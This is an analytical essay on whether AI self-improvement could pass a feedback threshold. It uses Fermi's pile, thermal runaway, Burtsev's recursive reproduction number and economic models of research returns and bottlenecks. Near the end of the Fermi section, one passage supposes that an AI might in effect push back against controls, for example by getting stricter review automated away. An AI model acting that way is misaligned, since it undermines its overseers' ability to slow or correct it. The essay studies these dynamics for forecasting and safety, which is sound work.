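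Suppose a singer's microphone feeds a loudspeaker in the same room. The microphone picks up the singer's voice, the speaker plays it, and the microphone picks up part of that sound again. If the loop gain is g, a sound of size 1 comes back with size g, then g², then g³. The total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

With g = 0.5 the total is 2, so feedback doubles the effect, and with g = 0.9 the total is 10. At g = 1 every trip adds as much as the one before, so the sum grows without limit. Above 1 the formula no longer applies, because every trip adds more than the last and even a faint noise keeps growing.

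Small changes in g matter most when g is close to 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total only from 2 to 2.2, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the total from 10 to 20. It is also hard to tell from the early trips whether g is above or below 1. After ten trips, the running total is 10.5 if g = 0.99 and 11.6 if g = 1.01, although the first total will level off at 100 and the second will keep growing without limit.

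A microphone held too near its speaker howls because the loop gain is above 1. The howl stops growing because the amplifier can put out only as much power as its supply provides. Near that limit, increases in the input add less and less to the output. This effect, called saturation, lowers the loop gain until the howl holds steady. The power supply determines how loud the howl gets, but whether it starts depends on the loop gain for faint sounds. Knowing that a loop has a ceiling therefore isn't enough to determine whether its gain starts above or below 1.

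### Fermi's pile

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases two or three more neutrons. Some of these split other atoms, and the rest are lost. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one, so it is the reaction's loop gain.

The physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard needed a neutron multiplication factor above 1 from materials that barely allowed it. *Air Cooled Neutronic Reactor* (Fermi and Szilard, 1958), a patent they filed in 1945, lists how neutrons are lost. Uranium can absorb them without splitting, graphite and impurities absorb others, and some leak out through the surface. A few parts per million of boron could be enough to prevent a chain reaction. Their best arrangement of natural uranium and graphite gave a factor of 1.07 before leakage. A larger pile loses a smaller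 share of its neutrons through its surface, so the factor for the whole pile reaches 1 at a critical size.

Fermi's team built the first such pile at the University of Chicago in 1942 and measured its neutrons as it grew. Uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself, and the pile multiplied them by roughly 1/(1 − g). *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives the readings from a test foil near the centre.

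| Layers built | Counts per minute | Radius squared ÷ counts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The ratio in the last column, which uses an effective radius in centimetres, falls to zero when the multiplication factor reaches 1. A straight line through the readings at layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at layer 53, and a line through the last two readings reaches it at layer 56. The team could therefore estimate where the threshold lay. They put in strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, well before reaching it, and stopped building at layer 57.

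On 2 December, Fermi's team pulled the last cadmium rod out in steps. *Time Out for Lunch* recounts that the neutron level rose after each early step and then levelled off. Before the final step, Fermi said that this time the level would keep climbing, and it did. He could predict this because he understood the process that produced the graph, while someone who had only watched the graph would have expected it to level off again. Yudkowsky draws this lesson from the pile in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

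Yudkowsky's figures for the pile mostly match other accounts, and the one discrepancy doesn't affect his argument. His multiplication factor of 1.0006 matches Fermi's report, and his figure of 28 minutes for the run matches *The Curve is Exponential*, another account of the day. He writes that the neutron level doubled every two minutes, but Fermi reports that it doubled about every minute with all the cadmium out, and gives a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. Physicists usually use that term for the time a quantity takes to grow 2.7-fold, which would mean doubling every 83 seconds. The United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* defines it as the doubling time, which may explain the discrepancy.

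### Why the time per generation matters

At a factor of 1.0006, the number of neutrons takes about 1,155 generations to double. Yudkowsky says that if the neutrons released at the moment of fission had reached this factor alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. That rate implies a generation of about 0.09 milliseconds. If a generation in graphite lasted one millisecond, doubling would take 1.2 seconds, still too fast for anyone to control by hand.

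The pile was slower because a few neutrons come out late, when fragments of the split atoms decay. Yudkowsky puts these delayed neutrons at 0.6 per cent of the total. The same United States Government report describes a 1942 experiment that found 1.0 per cent, give or take 0.2, with half-lives between 2.5 and 57 seconds. On either figure, the prompt neutrons, which come out at once, had a factor of about 0.99. They could not keep the reaction going alone, so it grew at the pace of the delayed neutrons.

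A rough calculation shows how much the delayed neutrons slowed the reaction. The 1942 half-lives imply an average delay of about 18 seconds. If 0.6 per cent of neutrons arrive 18 seconds late and the rest arrive almost at once, the average generation lasts about 0.1 seconds. The 1,155 generations then take about two minutes, close to what Fermi measured.

In a bomb, by contrast, a generation lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second, and the explosion takes about 80 times as long, or about a microsecond, according to *Time of Reaction*.

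The same arithmetic applies to any feedback loop. One that grows 1 per cent a day doubles in 70 days, while one that grows 50 per cent a year takes about 20 months. Yudkowsky calls the AI in his explosion scenario "prompt critical". In this analogy, rewritten software corresponds to the prompt neutrons and new chip factories to the delayed ones. If the loop gain exceeds 1 only when the factories are included, growth will be roughly as slow as their construction.

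### Exponential growth and thermal runaway

A nuclear chain reaction is not a precedent for growth faster than exponential. When the pile passed the threshold, Fermi announced, "The curve is exponential." A neutron's chance of splitting an atom didn't depend on how many other neutrons were in the pile, so the factor stayed constant and the growth exponent p was 1. Hyperbolic growth would have required the factor to keep rising, or the generations to keep getting shorter, as the neutrons multiplied. Yudkowsky says the factor in a nuclear explosion might be about 2.3. If it stays there, the reaction in a bomb also grows exponentially, with an extremely short doubling time, until the bomb blows itself apart.

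Thermal runaway is a better analogy. Some chemical reactions give off heat and speed up as they get hotter. As a rule of thumb, their rate doubles with every 10 degrees Celsius. Suppose a tank of chemicals produces 100 watts of heat at the temperature of its surroundings, and this output doubles with every 10 degrees above that. Its cooling system removes a fixed number of watts for each degree the tank is hotter than its surroundings.

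| Degrees above surroundings | Heat produced, watts | Removed at 20 watts per degree | Removed at 18 watts per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 180 |
| 15 | 283 | 300 | 270 |
| 20 | 400 | 400 | 360 |
| 25 | 566 | 500 | 450 |

With the stronger cooling, the tank settles at 10 degrees above its surroundings. If it is warmed to 15 degrees above, it cools back down, but past 20 it produces more heat than the cooling removes, and its temperature runs away. The loop gain, which is the extra heat produced per degree of warming divided by the extra heat removed, is 0.7 at 10 degrees and 1.4 at 20. With the cooling 10 per cent weaker, the tank never reaches a balance and its temperature always runs away.

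Late in the runaway, cooling hardly matters, and each 10-degree rise takes half as long as the one before. If one takes eight minutes, the next takes four and the one after that two, so the modeled temperature becomes infinite after 16 minutes in total. A real tank would boil, burst or run out of chemicals before then.

### A threshold for AI research

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI research as a loop with a threshold. It measures capability by how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so each equal step in capability is an equal percentage fall in cost.

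Three quantities determine whether the loop amplifies itself. One is the recursive gain, a, which measures how much an improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. If a = 3, a capability step of 0.01 makes research about 3 per cent more productive.

Only part of that benefit reaches the next system. AI-written code may fail its tests, wait for human review or never make it into a training run. Burtsev uses the term "operational closure", or χ, for the fraction that survives the development pipeline. χ doesn't measure autonomy, so a laboratory where people check everything efficiently can have a higher χ than a fully automated one whose output is mostly useless.

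Meanwhile, further progress gets harder. The hardening rate, σ, measures how quickly. If σ = 2, the same step of 0.01 makes further progress about 2 per cent slower, leaving feedback aside. The ratio of the two effects is

R = χa/σ

With a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, the step makes research 1.5 per cent faster through feedback and 2 per cent slower through hardening, so R is 0.75 and progress slows slightly. Burtsev calls R the recursive reproduction number. If a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of its expected path, its lead shrinks over time when R is below 1 and grows when R is above 1. When R is below 1, feedback also multiplies the effect of a small, steady push by 1/(1 − R), as in the amplifier formula.

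R in Burtsev's equation differs from the multiplication factor of a nuclear pile. The reaction in a pile grows exponentially when the factor is constant and above 1, whereas R = 1 already gives exponential growth. If χ, a and σ stay constant and feedback is immediate, the efficiency of AI (the inverse of its cost) follows the growth law with p = 1 + χa − σ. When R is above 1, p is also above 1, and growth is hyperbolic, as in thermal runaway. Cunningham and colleagues derived a closely related threshold from economic elasticities.

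### Fast progress below the threshold, slow progress above it

Research funding, staff and computing power don't appear in R. In the basic model, doubling them brings the benefits of feedback sooner but also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, and the two effects cancel in the ratio. A laboratory can therefore progress quickly even when R is well below 1.

In Burtsev's scenarios, AI starts at 0 on a scale where the current research approach can't take it past 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, is at 0.5, and superintelligence is at 0.8. With no feedback, AI reaches these levels after 24 and 96 years. With feedback at a = 3, R rises above 1 for a while, and the times fall to 12.9 and 24.7 years. Doubling baseline research productivity with no feedback would halve the original times to 12 and 48 years. That system would reach AGI slightly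 before the self-amplifying one, but superintelligence about 23 years after it.

The next table shows how R changes in the scenario with a = 3. Burtsev assumes that χ rises with capability, because better AI produces more work that survives the pipeline, and that σ rises as AI approaches the limit of 1.

| Capability | χ | σ | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 0.99 |
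| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (AGI) | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 (superintelligence) | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.30 |

In Burtsev's model, R exceeds 1 only between capabilities of about 0.1 and 0.3, and the speed of progress rises by less than 2 per cent over that range. No one would notice the threshold on a graph of capability. Fermi's pile also changed slowly near its threshold. With a control rod only a centimetre past the critical position, its relaxation time was about four hours. A growth rate that passes smoothly through zero is close to zero just before and after. The feedback delay in Burtsev's model slows the signal further and limits how fast amplification can become.

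Neither a steep capability curve nor a steady one is evidence of whether R is above or below 1, though people often argue about recursive self-improvement as if it were. Money and chips could have produced a steep curve. To judge R, we need to know whether each improvement makes the next one easier to get than it would otherwise have been.

### How hardening ends the episode

In the table, R falls after its peak because χ can't rise above 1 while σ keeps rising. Burtsev proves that if hardening grows without limit near some ceiling and the gain from feedback doesn't, R must eventually fall below 1. The proof is correct and shows that self-amplification can be temporary. But because it assumes the ceiling, it gives no independent reason to think that AI research will run out of discoveries soon.

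A temporary episode can still be large. With a = 15, R stays above 1 until capability reaches about 0.87, well past superintelligence. AI reaches AGI after 4.5 years and superintelligence less than six months later. With a = 0.5, R never exceeds 1, and going from AGI to superintelligence takes almost 53 years.

A new idea, such as a better way to train models, could also raise the ceiling, which would lower σ at the current level of capability and immediately raise R. Burtsev therefore expects there could be several episodes, each ending when researchers have exhausted one approach. Capability gained in one episode carries over to the next.

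### Laboratories that cross the threshold together

Companies learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use the same software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two identical laboratories each have R = 0.7, so improvements would die out in either one alone. If each improvement in one laboratory also produces 0.4 of an improvement in the other, an improvement of size 1 leads to 0.7 in the laboratory that made it and 0.4 in its rival, or 1.1 in total. The next round totals 1.21, and the improvements keep growing.

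When there are more laboratories and the transfers between them are unequal, Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix and calculates its spectral radius, the factor by which the whole network multiplies improvements per round once their proportions settle. In one of his scenarios, three laboratories, each below the threshold, share their advances freely. They reach AGI slightly sooner than a group of secretive competitors, after 9.8 years rather than 10.4, despite putting in 20 per cent less research effort. The first of them then takes another 2.8 years to reach superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years in the secretive group.

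Burtsev chose a strong transfer between the open laboratories, so the comparison can't show whether real openness has this effect. But it does show a weakness in any safety test that covers only one company, because a laboratory could accurately measure R below 1 for its own loop while R for the whole industry is above 1.

### What Fermi could measure

Burtsev presents these timelines as illustrations, not forecasts. He set the case without feedback to reach AGI in 2050, in line with recent expert surveys, and picked half a year as a plausible delay. Nobody has measured the other values, so he chose them to produce different kinds of behaviour.

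Fermi was in a much better position because his team had tested each combination of uranium and graphite in smaller piles, but they still misjudged how large the full pile had to be. According to the United States Government's report, it reached the threshold at three-quarters of the height required by the most cautious estimate. Fermi concluded that the tests had underestimated the materials' multiplication factors by about 0.003 or 0.004. Though small, this error was at least five times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile's multiplication factor exceeded 1. The mistake did no harm because the team kept measuring as they built, and any one of the cadmium strips could stop the reaction.

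AI research has no measurement equivalent to the ratio that fell to zero at layer 56. Current tests measure how well AI systems carry out research tasks, but Burtsev points out that they don't measure how much a better system speeds up the development of its successor. To find R, researchers would need to estimate that effect, how much of it survives the pipeline, and how quickly research is getting harder. To predict the speed of self-improvement, they would also need to know the length of the cycle.

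Even with good estimates, people might not be able to keep R where they want it. Yudkowsky says he doesn't intend the pile as an argument by analogy, and he notes that uranium bricks don't push a cadmium rod back out, whereas an AI or a company might in effect do so. For example, stricter review might lower χ at first but then lead people to automate the reviewing.

The comparison with amplifiers and reactors therefore helps identify what to measure and shows why a smooth record can't rule out a threshold just ahead, but it doesn't give R a value. Burtsev's main scenarios use recursive gains from 0.5 to 15, and no measurement yet excludes either end of that range.

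## Can the feedback loop outrun diminishing returns to research?

Nobody has measured the quantities in Burtsev's ratio, but economists have spent decades studying whether a similar feedback loop can outpace the rising difficulty of research in other industries. Their standard model gives a threshold that researchers can try to estimate from past data.

### Jones's model of ideas

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how new ideas drive economic growth. Ord gives its central equation as

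dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponents λ and β describe two kinds of diminishing returns.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures duplication of effort. Twice as many researchers working at the same time get less than twice as much done, because they repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. With λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.68 times as fast.

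The positive exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of δ L^λ A^(−β), which falls as A rises if L stays the same. With β = 0.5 and the same number of researchers, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent.

If the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth exponent is p = 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones suggested that technology has still grown exponentially because it supported an exponentially growing population, which supplied more researchers.

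### When the researchers are software

Now suppose that AI can do all the research, and let A be its efficiency, meaning how much work it does per unit of compute. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The supply of research labour is therefore compute times efficiency, or L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With compute fixed, p = 1 + λ − β, so p exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, that is, when the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio is the returns to research. When research effort grows steadily, each doubling of the total effort so far yields r doublings of efficiency.

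The table shows what happens with λ = 0.75 and three values of β, if the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Growth exponent, p | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 1.3 months | 6 months | 28.5 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 2.6 years | 5 years | 12.3 years |

In every column, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies research speed by 1.68. When β = 0.5, harder problems reduce the resulting speed by 29 per cent, so the percentage growth rate still rises by 19 per cent with each doubling. When β = 1, harder problems halve the speed, so the growth rate falls by 16 per cent.

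This r differs from the r in Ord's paper, which is the exponent p. Both cross 1 at the same point, but a reader who mistook r = 1.5 in the left-hand column for the exponent would expect much faster acceleration than the model predicts.

The threshold matters less in the short run than the table suggests. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Suppose research labour jumps a hundredfold. With λ = 0.75, research speeds up about 32-fold, and the ten doublings that take 12.3 years in the right-hand column take under five months. Growth slows from the start, because r is only 0.75 and so fails the test for acceleration, but it doesn't return to its old pace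 until efficiency has risen a millionfold. This assumes that no ceiling, shortage of compute or slow training run limits progress first.

Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in AI labour and not really in intelligence, since A only measures how efficiently AI does research of a given quality. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent and would presumably choose the better mix of efficiency and intelligence improvements. That seems right if the model describes efficiency correctly, but working on intelligence wouldn't help if β is larger than λ and intelligence is just as hard to improve.

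### A condition for partial automation

Jones's equation with L = C × A assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that also applies when people still do some of it. They draw the process as a diagram of arrows, each labelled with an elasticity. They then multiply the elasticities along each loop, add the products and compare the total with 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms directly speeds up the next discoveries by 0.4 per cent. It also makes AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up discoveries by 0.9 per cent. The loop through capability therefore adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 per cent, for a total of 1.12 per cent. Growth accelerates because the total is above 1. If people have to check so much of the AI's work that the 0.9 falls to 0.5, the total falls to 0.8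 and growth slows.

The same condition can be rearranged as a product of three terms:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

In the fully automated Jones model, the last two terms multiply to 1, so the condition is r > 1. If AI supplies only part of the effort and those terms multiply to 0.4, r has to exceed 2.5. A value of r that would be high enough after full automation may therefore be far too low before it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from a rough calibration, that today's loop is below the threshold.

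The total can also change as AI improves. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, a one per cent improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. Once the process is nine times as efficient, it uses only a tenth of the compute still needed, and another one per cent improvement raises overall efficiency by 0.1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce "growth spurts" that stall unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

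They also separate the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that are useful across the economy. Only the narrow abilities contribute to the feedback loop, so AI could pass the threshold by continuing to improve at well-defined optimisation problems while its usefulness elsewhere grew at an ordinary pace.

### Falling productivity does not rule out acceleration

Sceptics often cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* divided the growth rate of each technology by the number of researchers working on it, and found that this measure of research productivity had fallen in almost every field it examined, from farming to semiconductors. Doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s.

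Cunningham and colleagues conclude from this work that the direct elasticity, 1 − β in Jones's equation, is well below 1 in traditional industries. They conclude the same for software, citing Eth and Davidson's report and a 2024 survey of estimation methods by Ege Erdil and colleagues. So we shouldn't expect software progress to accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers.

But a direct elasticity below 1 means only that β is above 0. Acceleration in the automated case depends on whether β is above λ, and research productivity falls either way. In the left-hand column of the table, where growth explodes, each AI researcher contributes less with every doubling.

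Productivity per researcher in the chip industry fell by about 94 per cent, but r was still nearly 5. Chip density doubled roughly 20 times over the period, while the research effort needed to keep that pace steady doubled only about 4.2 times. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, that number would have grown 18-fold after a little over four doublings of density instead of 20, and progress would have accelerated.

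When the researchers are software, improving the technology also increases the workforce. Denser chips had no such direct effect, because chip researchers had to be born, trained and paid, and their numbers grew at a rate that had little to do with the latest chip. Kremer's model has the same kind of link between technology and population. Bloom's data can't test this link because it was missing in the industries he studied.

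### Estimates for AI software

Jones's equation suggests a way to estimate r. If efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, then δ L^λ A^(−β) must be constant, so the growth of L^λ exactly offsets the growth of A^β. It follows that

r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Both rates here are continuous ones, so a quantity that triples every year counts as growing at the logarithm of 3.

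Forethought estimates the first rate mainly from language models. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to train one to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95 per cent confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). An informal analysis of prices found that the cost of running models of equal performance halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021. Forethought thinks the training figure is too slow, because it leaves out improvements made after the main training run, and the price figure is too fast, because it also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. It estimates that efficiency doubles every six months.

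Rates of improvement in other fields vary widely. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition, every four months in Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota, though the last two figures come from rougher analyses of short periods. Among computer algorithms in general, almost half of the types studied had barely improved on large datasets over several decades.

Forethought measures research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. It finds that efficiency has probably grown faster than effort, which would put r above 1.

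The next table shows how sensitive this conclusion is to the growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies finding that the number of staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. They also list estimates of efficiency growth, from threefold a year for the main training stage to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Forethought's six-month doubling is equivalent to a fourfold rise per year, and the slow end of Epoch's range is a 1.8-fold rise.

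| Yearly rise in efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 4-fold | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

More of these values are above 1 than below it. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold growth for both quantities, which puts r exactly at the threshold of 1.

They also count compute for experiments as research effort, which Forethought's headcount leaves out. This doesn't change their value of r, because they assume staff and compute both triple every year, but it would if the two grew at different rates. They cite one estimate that the stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and another that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If salaries are also a third of all research spending, the rest goes to compute, staff doubles each year and compute grows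 3.3-fold, then total effort rises about 2.8-fold a year. With efficiency tripling each year, r is 1.1, whereas counting only people gives 1.6. Even an r above 1 on the broader measure might not be enough if the supply of compute stopped growing.

Other problems with the data could make the estimates too high or too low. The number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently models run, but most studies measure how efficiently they train. Forethought assumes that the two have improved at a similar pace. It also argues that new capabilities, which nobody has a good way to measure, may have mattered more than efficiency. If so, the true return is higher than the table shows.

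However, a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that training efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the measured progress may therefore have depended on companies using ever more compute. If training efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year, r would be between 0.4 and 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that applying a return estimated from human researchers to AI researchers relies on a more basic assumption, that all kinds of research effort are interchangeable once added up. AI researchers might instead find the easy improvements quickly and then get stuck. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people have often noticed this pattern when AI agents work alone on optimising an algorithm. If so, r would be lower for AI researchers than for people, at least until AI gets better at finding new approaches.

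Forethought's case that r is above 1 is reasonable, but calling this "likely" seems a little strong. The estimate is a ratio of two growth rates, each uncertain by a factor of about two, and it changes with what counts as effort. The evidence does rule out confidence that full automation would fail to produce acceleration, since nothing in the record of AI software suggests returns that low.

### Loops through chips and money

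AI could help improve other technologies as well as software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, connect several fields of research in what they call an innovation network. Better software helps researchers design chips, better chips run more automated researchers, and both raise productivity in the rest of the economy. A richer economy can then spend more on research and computing hardware, which creates a financial feedback loop. Growth becomes super-exponential if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

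Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this model, give a version of the condition in which the contributions add. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software loop contributes 0.6. Revenue from better AI buys more compute and data for training, which contributes 0.3, and it also buys compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, which contributes 0.24. None of these would be enough alone, but their total of 1.14 is above the threshold. The loops that depend on revenue are likely to be slower, because people have to sell the product, raise the funds and build the data centres.

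So a network can accelerate even if r for software is below 1. Estimates of software returns alone can't rule out explosive growth in the wider economy, just as measuring one laboratory can't rule out a self-amplifying industry in Burtsev's model.

In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors. Under these assumptions, output reaches a singularity within six years.

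In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give a condition for explosive growth that depends only on the share of income that goes to workers, how quickly returns diminish in each field of technology, and the share of tasks AI performs in each sector. If AI performed the same share of tasks in every sector, 8 per cent would double long-run growth in their model and 13 per cent would make it explosive, so the effect of automation is far from proportional.

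Thirteen per cent sounds implausibly low, and the historical returns to chip research probably explain much of why it is so low. Davidson and colleagues find that diminishing returns have been much weaker in hardware than in other sectors, which fits the r of nearly 5 above. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods. The result therefore depends on chip research continuing to yield returns as high as it did under Moore's law.

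Davidson and colleagues also note that if the feedback loops are only just strong enough to pass the threshold, output may take many decades to reach the singularity. The six-year figure assumes that software research is completely automated from the start, which puts the economy well past the threshold. It is not a forecast of when AI will be able to do that research.

### Weak links

The assumption that critics attack most is that a large enough supply of AI labour can always make up for a shortage of human labour. The calculations behind both the 13 per cent and the six years rely on it. Suppose AI does half the tasks in a project and people do the other half. Under this assumption, a hundred times as much AI labour makes output ten times as large, ten thousand times as much makes it a hundred times as large, and output can keep growing without limit as AI labour increases.

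Now suppose that the project needs every task finished and that each half takes the same time at first. A hundred times as much AI labour makes the AI's half almost instant, but the project goes only 1.98 times as fast. With ten thousand times as much, it goes 2.00 times as fast. The elasticity of output with respect to AI labour starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.01 after the first hundredfold increase, so the feedback loop is very weak by the time AI labour is plentiful.

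Charles Jones, whose 1995 model the optimists use, makes this argument with Christopher Tonetti in a 2026 paper on how "weak links" restrain explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues call the effect "endogenous dampening" and say it would make AI-driven growth trail off. They agree that such bottlenecks are an important part of the economics of AI, but they respond that AI will also take over new tasks, and that growth can still be explosive if it does so fast enough.

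This answer is mathematically correct, but it requires AI to keep taking over more of the work, rather than to do so once. As long as people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, Thorstad's bottleneck argument limits the speedup to tenfold. To double that limit, AI has to take over half of the remaining work, and to double it again, half of the 5 per cent still left. The tasks that remain are presumably hard to automate.

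The objection is strongest against the wider network, where the remaining tasks include building factories, running clinical trials and persuading people to buy things. It is weaker against the software loop after full automation, because no human tasks are left there. The dispute over software is then about inputs other than labour.

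## Do supply and transport limits apply to software?

Even if AI systems did all AI research, a shortage of chips, electricity or data could slow their self-improvement. An animal stops growing under a similar limit, when its blood vessels deliver only enough energy to maintain the cells it already has. If software depends on its supplies in the same way, self-improvement should slow down too.

### What the animal model assumes

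West, Brown and Enquist's growth model is based on several assumptions about cells and the vessels that feed them, and only some of these assumptions have a counterpart in software.

| Assumption about animals | Does it hold for software? |
|---|---|
| A shared network must feed every new cell | Partly: a running copy needs chips and power, but a stored copy needs almost nothing |
| Making a new cell takes energy | Hardly: copying a program costs almost nothing |
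| Every cell costs the same to maintain | No: a more efficient program needs less compute |
| The smallest vessels are the same size in every animal | No: newer chips do more work each |
| The network gets longer as the body grows | Partly: chips that work together must exchange data |

The difference in upkeep matters most. In the model, an animal's final mass is (a/b)^4, where a measures supply and b measures upkeep. If every cell needed half as much energy, the animal would still stop growing, but at 16 times the mass. To grow forever, it would have to halve its cells' needs every time its mass rose 16-fold. Cells can't keep halving their needs, because a living cell always has to replace worn-out proteins and maintain its membrane.

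Software has more room to reduce the resources it needs. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which the hardware never changes and at first can run only one AI researcher. The AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The two AIs then need 1.5 months for the next doubling, each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the number of AIs in the model becomes infinite after eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and later ones take longer still.

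A fixed supply of compute therefore doesn't limit the amount of research the way a fixed blood supply limits the amount of tissue. A piece of research must require some minimum amount of compute, but nobody knows how far above that minimum today's programs are. The toy model also assumes that papers need only researchers, whereas real AI research needs experiments too.

### Amdahl's law

Thorstad's bottleneck argument is an application of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If 10 per cent of the work can't go any faster and the rest becomes s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

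1/(0.1 + 0.9/s)

This is about 9.2 when s = 100, and it approaches a ceiling of 10 as s increases.

Amdahl's law is exact when the steps of a job are fixed, but research is more flexible. People can move from tasks AI has taken over to those that remain, and doing more of one task can sometimes make up for doing less of another. Tadepalli includes both effects in his model. If AI can do 90 per cent of research tasks and has unlimited compute, his formula and the degree of flexibility he assumes imply that research output can rise about 370-fold, compared with tenfold under Amdahl's law. If AI can do only half the tasks, output can rise about sixfold, compared with twofold. The limit therefore depends on how flexible research is as well as on the share of work AI can't do.

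In the same model, growth accelerates only if AI both becomes more efficient and learns new tasks. If it only becomes more efficient, the work still left to humans eventually holds research back. An AI that learns new tasks without becoming more efficient has to spread the same compute over more work. Suppose a company has just enough compute for its AI to match its human researchers. Even if the AI learned every task, research output would only double. Tadepalli finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of his simulations, though his model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments.

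### A spurt that stalls

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect when AI improves only part of the training process follow from a simple formula. If two processes have efficiencies A₁ and A₂, the compute that each one needs is the inverse of its efficiency. Since the two amounts add up, the overall efficiency A satisfies

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose AI can improve only A₂. In the table, A₁ stays at 10 and A₂ starts at 1.11, so A starts at 1 and the process that AI can improve initially uses 90 per cent of the compute. A₂ grows by 10 per cent a month at first, and its growth rate rises in proportion to A because more efficient AI does more research.

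| A₂ | Monthly growth rate of A₂ | A | Monthly growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 10% | 1 | 9% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 2 | 16% |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 25% |
| 40 | 80% | 8 | 16% |
| 90 | 90% | 9 | 9% |
| 990 | 99% | 9.9 | 1% |

Overall growth accelerates until A reaches 5 and then slows almost to nothing, even though A₂ keeps growing faster. Someone who measured only A₂ would think an explosion was still under way, while measurements of A from the first half of the spurt might lead them to predict a singularity.

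A process may also stall because it is close to its own limit. For example, if code uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, no rewrite can make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. If they are right, the work that needs expensive experiments is likely to hold back the rest.

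### Can AI labour replace experimental compute?

AI companies test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its products. A million AI researchers would presumably have far more ideas than the company had the compute to test.

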